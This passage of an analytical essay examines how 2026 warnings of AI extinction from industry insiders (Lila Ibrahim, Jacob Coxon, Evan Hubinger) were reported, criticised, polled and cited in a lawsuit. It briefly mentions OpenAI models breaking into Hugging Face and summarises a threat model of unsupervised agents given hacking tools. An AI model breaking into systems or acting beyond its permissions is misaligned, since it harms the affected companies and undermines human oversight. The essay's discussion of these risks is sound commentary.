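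The 2025 evidence on AI's effect on jobs was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both studies predate the most capable AI agents.

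In October 2026, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, wrote in a Substack note announcing a new essay that AI agents had improved exponentially, yet the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that individual skill is only half of what matters, and the other half is how well many AI agents work together. Companies stop growing partly because large organisations are hard to manage. If agents could coordinate much better than people do, companies could grow past that limit and the economy could look very different.

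This supports Musk's view a little, because it explains how AI could be brilliant at mathematics while GDP hardly moves, and how that could change. Imas expects the effect to appear in wages before employment or market structure, so if Musk is right about 2036, wages should be changing in very unusual ways well before then.

### Whether ignorance counts equally against good and bad outcomes

Ibrahim's position might be that nobody can foresee the details of the future, which is obviously true. It might also be that nobody can say anything useful about how likely different futures are, but that would undercut her own remarks. She made a conditional prediction when she warned Royle that neglecting both the dangers and the benefits would end badly, and she told TIME that every AI company will one day have an officer like her. Anticipating what AI systems will be able to do is also a large part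 of her job.

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also concedes that nobody can know the future with any precision and that his picture of a world with powerful AI consists of guesses. He offers it in detail anyway because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than "a highly hedged and abstract one". Readers can point out which of his guesses look wrong, but "we can't really predict" gives them no specific guess to dispute.

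Unpredictability counts against confidence in either extreme. Anyone who rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom because the future is too uncertain should also doubt Musk's claim that AI will most likely be great. But this doesn't mean that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. A person who knows nothing might give extinction a probability of one half, because the two possibilities are extinction and survival. If the same person splits survival into "people flourish" and "people are miserable", extinction gets one third. The probability changes even though the facts haven't, so the odds can't be worked out from ignorance alone.

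Very good futures may be harder to reach than tolerable ones. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a society could avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of what it might have achieved because of one serious moral mistake. If a wonderful future requires five independent things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. The argument that a superintelligence would cause extinction also has five premises, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Uncertainty about each step makes both extremes less likely and mixed futures more likely.

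Even if the odds of good and bad surprises were equal, people shouldn't treat the two alike. Musk has suggested that saving for retirement will become pointless, and Fortune (2026) set this beside a survey in which fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. A 40-year-old who saves needlessly has missed some holidays. One who takes Musk's advice and finds in 2053 that money still matters is in serious trouble. The same reasoning applies with much greater force to extinction, which nobody can correct afterwards. (Musk himself worries that a universal high income could bring unrest and a crisis of meaning.)

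Amodei gives another reason to treat AI's risks and opportunities differently. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend much more on what people choose to do. On that view, an hour of work on risk does more good than an hour of work on opportunity. Ibrahim discusses the two together, and in her printed remarks to Fortune she seems keener to talk about the opportunities.

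There is a good case for her preference for thinking about "how we get to a future versus what the future is", though, because people can prepare without a forecast by avoiding decisions they couldn't reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open in this way, for instance by preventing an AI-backed autocracy, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, which would require a great deal of Google DeepMind.

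### Google DeepMind's own predictions

Royle could just as easily have contrasted Ibrahim with her own boss, Hassabis, as with Musk. In 2025 Hassabis told Wired that if all went well with AGI, people would fly to other stars and settle the galaxy. He expected this to "begin to happen in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). But he gave AGI only a 50 percent chance of arriving within five to ten years, so by his own estimate 2030 was about the earliest this could begin.

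Much depends on what "begin" means. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, which has travelled farther than any other spacecraft, would take about 75,000 years to travel that far. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, and about a million years to cross the galaxy. People could perhaps start designing such a ship in 2030. Musk's prediction about money is cautious compared with Hassabis's, which nobody at Google DeepMind seems to have corrected in public.

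His mood was different by July 2026, when he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. When the company advertised for a chief AGI economist in January 2026, it had already described the economy, which was part of his vision, as one of the "least understood" questions about a world with AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

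In September 2026 Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about such a world. A disclaimer on its site describes the essays as conversation starters and not Google's official view. In one of them, *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026), a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues that averting an apocalypse isn't enough and that people have to decide which transformations they want from AGI. With the disasters of the twentieth century in mind, he recommends a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope". Ibrahim's wish to discuss which diseases to cure fits this well. Her reluctance to describe a future state fits less well, because people can't choose a future that nobody will describe. She could describe a future she wants without predicting it.

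Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, come closer to her way of thinking. They assess eleven policies, partly by how well each would work in different scenarios. A longer paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings. If the guarantee were $20,000 and shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive another $15,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $40,000.

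In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse it turned out than the best choice would have. The table below uses invented scores out of 10 to show how to compare regrets without probabilities.

| Policy | Few jobs lost | Most jobs lost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Large basic income at once | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 7 | 3 |

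The negative income tax is close to the best policy in both futures, though it is the best in neither. Its payments rise automatically as earnings fall, so a government could adopt it without predicting how many jobs AI will take or deciding whether Musk is right.

The method still requires some judgement. Each future in the table counts fully, however unlikely, so somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

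## How warnings from inside AI companies are received

Ibrahim told Fortune that nobody can really predict the future, but journalists still turned her short answer about extinction into a warning.

Fortune's first headline for Royle's article seems to have been milder than the current one. The article's web address still describes Ibrahim as having "signed a statement warning" of extinction, which is a fair account of what she did in 2023. In the current headline, she "warns" in 2026 that the odds are "not zero".

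Someone who gives a warning normally raises a danger unprompted and wants the listener to act on it. A surgeon who is asked whether an operation could be fatal and replies that the risk isn't zero is only answering a question. Royle appears to have asked Ibrahim about the odds. She did add that silence about existential risk would be irresponsible, so "warns" has some basis, but the word makes her answer about the odds sound more urgent than it was.

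Other outlets rewrote the article within hours. In Turkey, Murat Ali Oral's *Google DeepMind yöneticisini geceleri uyutmayan iki yapay zekâ sorunu* (2026) led with the two AI "problems" that keep Ibrahim awake, although one was whether people are making the most of the opportunity. Zaeem Basir's *Can AI cause human extinction?* (2026), from the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, described her as sounding the alarm.

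Basir also quoted Ibrahim differently from Fortune. In his version, she says it would be irresponsible "not to keep talking about existential risks" and gives the speed of the technology as a reason. Royle's article has a shorter quotation with no reason, and mentions speed in a separate paraphrase about why nobody knows what comes next. Basir probably merged the two passages. He also wrote that Ibrahim wanted AI's dangers to have "equal priority" with nuclear war and pandemics, which goes beyond both the 2023 statement and anything Royle quotes. Someone who read only his article would think Ibrahim had gone to the press to raise an alarm.

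### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Ibrahim's remark seems to have spread little beyond such rewrites. A much blunter warning reached an enormous audience a month later, when Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

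His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two days later, Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million views. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people was smaller than the number of views. Still, the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and a friend of Forlini's who reports on arts and culture asked her what to do about the apocalypse.

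Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger's figure, over 10 percent within ten years, was no higher than some better-known people had already given. It was more unusual for the head of a company's alignment science team to write that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI systems, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, Axios reported. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low, a qualification that was easy to miss in the uproar. He was worried about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors.

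Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no proof and nothing for the public or regulators to act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company, so he wasn't really blowing the whistle on them.

These complaints are fair for some of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger and Marks backed up his claim about what AI developers believe, at least for themselves and people they know. But he gave little evidence for his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he even said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He added an opinion, but no new evidence, on whether AI could kill everybody.

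The computer scientist Cal Newport responded more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His title turns Hubinger's estimate into a threat, which is a bigger distortion than Fortune's turning an answer into a warning. His argument is more careful than his title. He says the danger comes from one type of system, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries it out. He thinks such programs are mostly harmless until developers give them hacking tools, remove the safeguards and let them run for days without supervision. Companies could stop building those now, he says, and lose almost no revenue.

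Newport is right that companies choose how much freedom to give an AI system. But customers pay for systems that can work for a long time without help, so the revenue at stake is probably larger than he suggests. He also doubts that such systems could become superintelligent on their own, which is a large part of his disagreement with Hubinger.

Politicians responded within two days. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings, with Democrats leading the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joining them. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

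Some of the political response was already under way. Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", mentioned a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" that he was preparing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon gave politicians an occasion to speak, but the summer's incidents gave them something specific to ask about. When Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that week, he asked about its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

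### Why this warning spread

People inside AI companies had issued warnings before Coxon's post, with far less effect. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) compares the post with the earlier resignations of Jan Leike from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic. The table adds Ibrahim's interview to this comparison.

| Speaker | Date | Resigned | Probability | Time span | Views on X |
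|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Yes | None | None | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Yes | None | None | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Lila Ibrahim | August 2026 | No | "Not zero" | None | Magazine interview |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Yes | None | By the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

Coxon's resignation and warning caused more uproar than the resignations of Leike and Sharma or the probabilities Hinton and Amodei had already given. Coxon's own post contained no probability. Hubinger supplied one afterwards, and according to Axios, his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". It is hard to separate the effect of his number from that of his job or his admission that there was no plan.

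The date may have mattered more. Most adults expect to be alive in 2030, so a danger that near affects their own plans and their children's. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the part he quotes is a complaint that the company put "shiny products" ahead of "safety culture". A casual reader could take that for office politics, but would not read Coxon's post that way.

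Lichtenberg gives more weight to the timing. He reports that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, as people worried about electricity bills, so by September many Americans already distrusted the industry. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders had also said that AI was entering a frightening phase.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim spoke to Fortune only a month earlier, when the Hugging Face break-in was already public and data centres were already unpopular. But she gave no date, accused nobody and kept her job.

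Some of it may have been luck. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often too.

A 2006 experiment shows how much chance can affect what becomes popular. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were split into eight groups and saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. If September 2026 could happen eight times,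 Coxon's post might go unnoticed in several of them. Its 150 million views are therefore poor evidence that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

### The charge of marketing

Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. They reason that software that might end the world must be very powerful, which may attract investors. Matteo Wong made a similar argument in *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, published in The Atlantic three days after the 2023 statement.

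Another version of the charge concerns regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Regulatory capture means rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. For example, if a safety law cost every AI developer $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank might have to close.

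The timing in 2026 made both versions more tempting. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it had filed confidentially to go public. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). When Hubinger posted in September, the share sale was weeks away and could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

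Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's value, and he had a good case, because he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives seems unlikely to raise its value.

His defence doesn't cover people who stayed. If their warnings were marketing, we would expect them to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon claimed the reverse, writing that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear privately. The Axios reporters, who had spent months talking to dozens of people inside these companies, also found them increasingly frightened, though they admitted that such vague warnings are impossible to check. If Coxon is right, "not zero" might be an example of this phrasing. But he worked at two other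 companies, and nothing he wrote is evidence about Ibrahim's private views.

Anthropic's official response doesn't fit the advertising theory well either. Its spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is how companies usually talk when they want to reassure people. In August the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted what appears to be Amodei's reply to complaints about Anthropic's messaging. The reply accepts a different criticism, that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised, and says the way to win back trust is "actually curing cancer".

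The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss. The same Anthropic spokesperson asked for a lawful way for companies to slow their releases together, and OpenAI was pressing that week for mandatory national safety requirements. Large companies might well do better under such rules than small ones. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, just as a seat belt manufacturer can profit from a law requiring seat belts and be right that they prevent deaths. The sensible precaution is to have people outside the industry write the rules, and to exempt developers too small to build dangerous systems.

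Jones wrote in his letter that views ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to talk of "marketing hype", and he concluded too quickly that governments must step in "either way". If the fears were only hype, existing laws against misleading investors might be enough, and a treaty on superintelligence would be pointless.

Ibrahim's answer would be ineffective as advertising, because she didn't boast about what Google's models can do and spent much of the interview arguing that people should think about practical uses of AI.

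### The charge of distraction

The other common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected in 2023 to warnings about out-of-control machines from "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch also wanted scientists to concentrate on known dangers. Examples include face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person and software that unfairly rejects job applicants. A company that talks about extinction might avoid awkward questions about both.

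Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the 2023 statement, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he said. Whether he is right depends partly on how people's attention works, which researchers can test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants what worried them.

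Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the critics' view that such warnings distract people from immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it is less useful against the form that probably worries Gebru most, which is about money and political effort. A survey respondent can be very worried about ten things at once, but a senator's staff may have time to write only one AI bill this year, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on the problem of biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions soon after people had read some headlines. They didn't test the effect of months of coverage,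 or whether a warning from an AI company's own staff affects people differently from one in a newspaper.

The political reaction to Coxon supports each side a little. Hawley's questions about Hugging Face concerned something that had already happened to a company, so fear of extinction seems to have increased scrutiny of present conduct. But the bill Cruz mentioned was about catastrophic risks. If Congress passes it and then feels it has dealt with AI, people wrongly denied jobs by an algorithm will have reason to think Gebru was right.

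### What the public fears

On 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Like "not zero", that wording covers very low odds, since a person who puts them at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Earlier that month, about two-thirds of respondents to another American poll saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

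Far fewer people agree when the question is whether extinction is likely. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, before the summer's incidents. In it, 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter said extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high.

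That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI as a top issue, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the share was about 5 or 6 percent. People who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely to treat it as a priority. They may think it is far off or that voting can't prevent it, or they may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

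In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Among liberals 42 percent were concerned, and among conservatives 45 percent. In a similarly worded poll in September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. So concern rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives, despite Cruz and Hawley. Distrust of the Trump administration or of technology billionaires could account for some of the rise.

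The uproar didn't make people more negative about AI in general, either. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. More people were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). Coxon and Hubinger had mostly been talking about the second danger.

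In the same poll, 47 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to halt work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more people preferred slowing to stopping. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they delay development. Only 24 percent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, so evidently many people share those leaders' fears but don't trust them to do anything about the danger.

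### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

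Courts usually exclude second-hand statements as hearsay, but they often allow a company's own statements to be used against it. A warning can help show that a company knew of a danger and carried on. It is much weaker proof that the danger is real, and the company can point out that nearly everyone who gives a p(doom) calls it a guess.

On that basis, Hubinger's posts would be far more useful to a plaintiff than Ibrahim's interview, because he gave a number and wrote that his employer had no plan. Ibrahim said only that the odds weren't zero, and a lawyer for Google could argue that this is true of almost anything. A judge might also ask whether an employee was speaking for the company. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity, whereas Ibrahim spoke to Fortune as a senior executive of Google DeepMind.

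The lawsuit gives companies a reason to tell their staff to say less. That would go against Ibrahim's view that it is irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and against the purpose of the 2023 statement, which its organisers wrote to make such fears easier to voice. But silence may not protect a company. None of Meta's leaders signed the statement, and the nonprofits sued Meta anyway.
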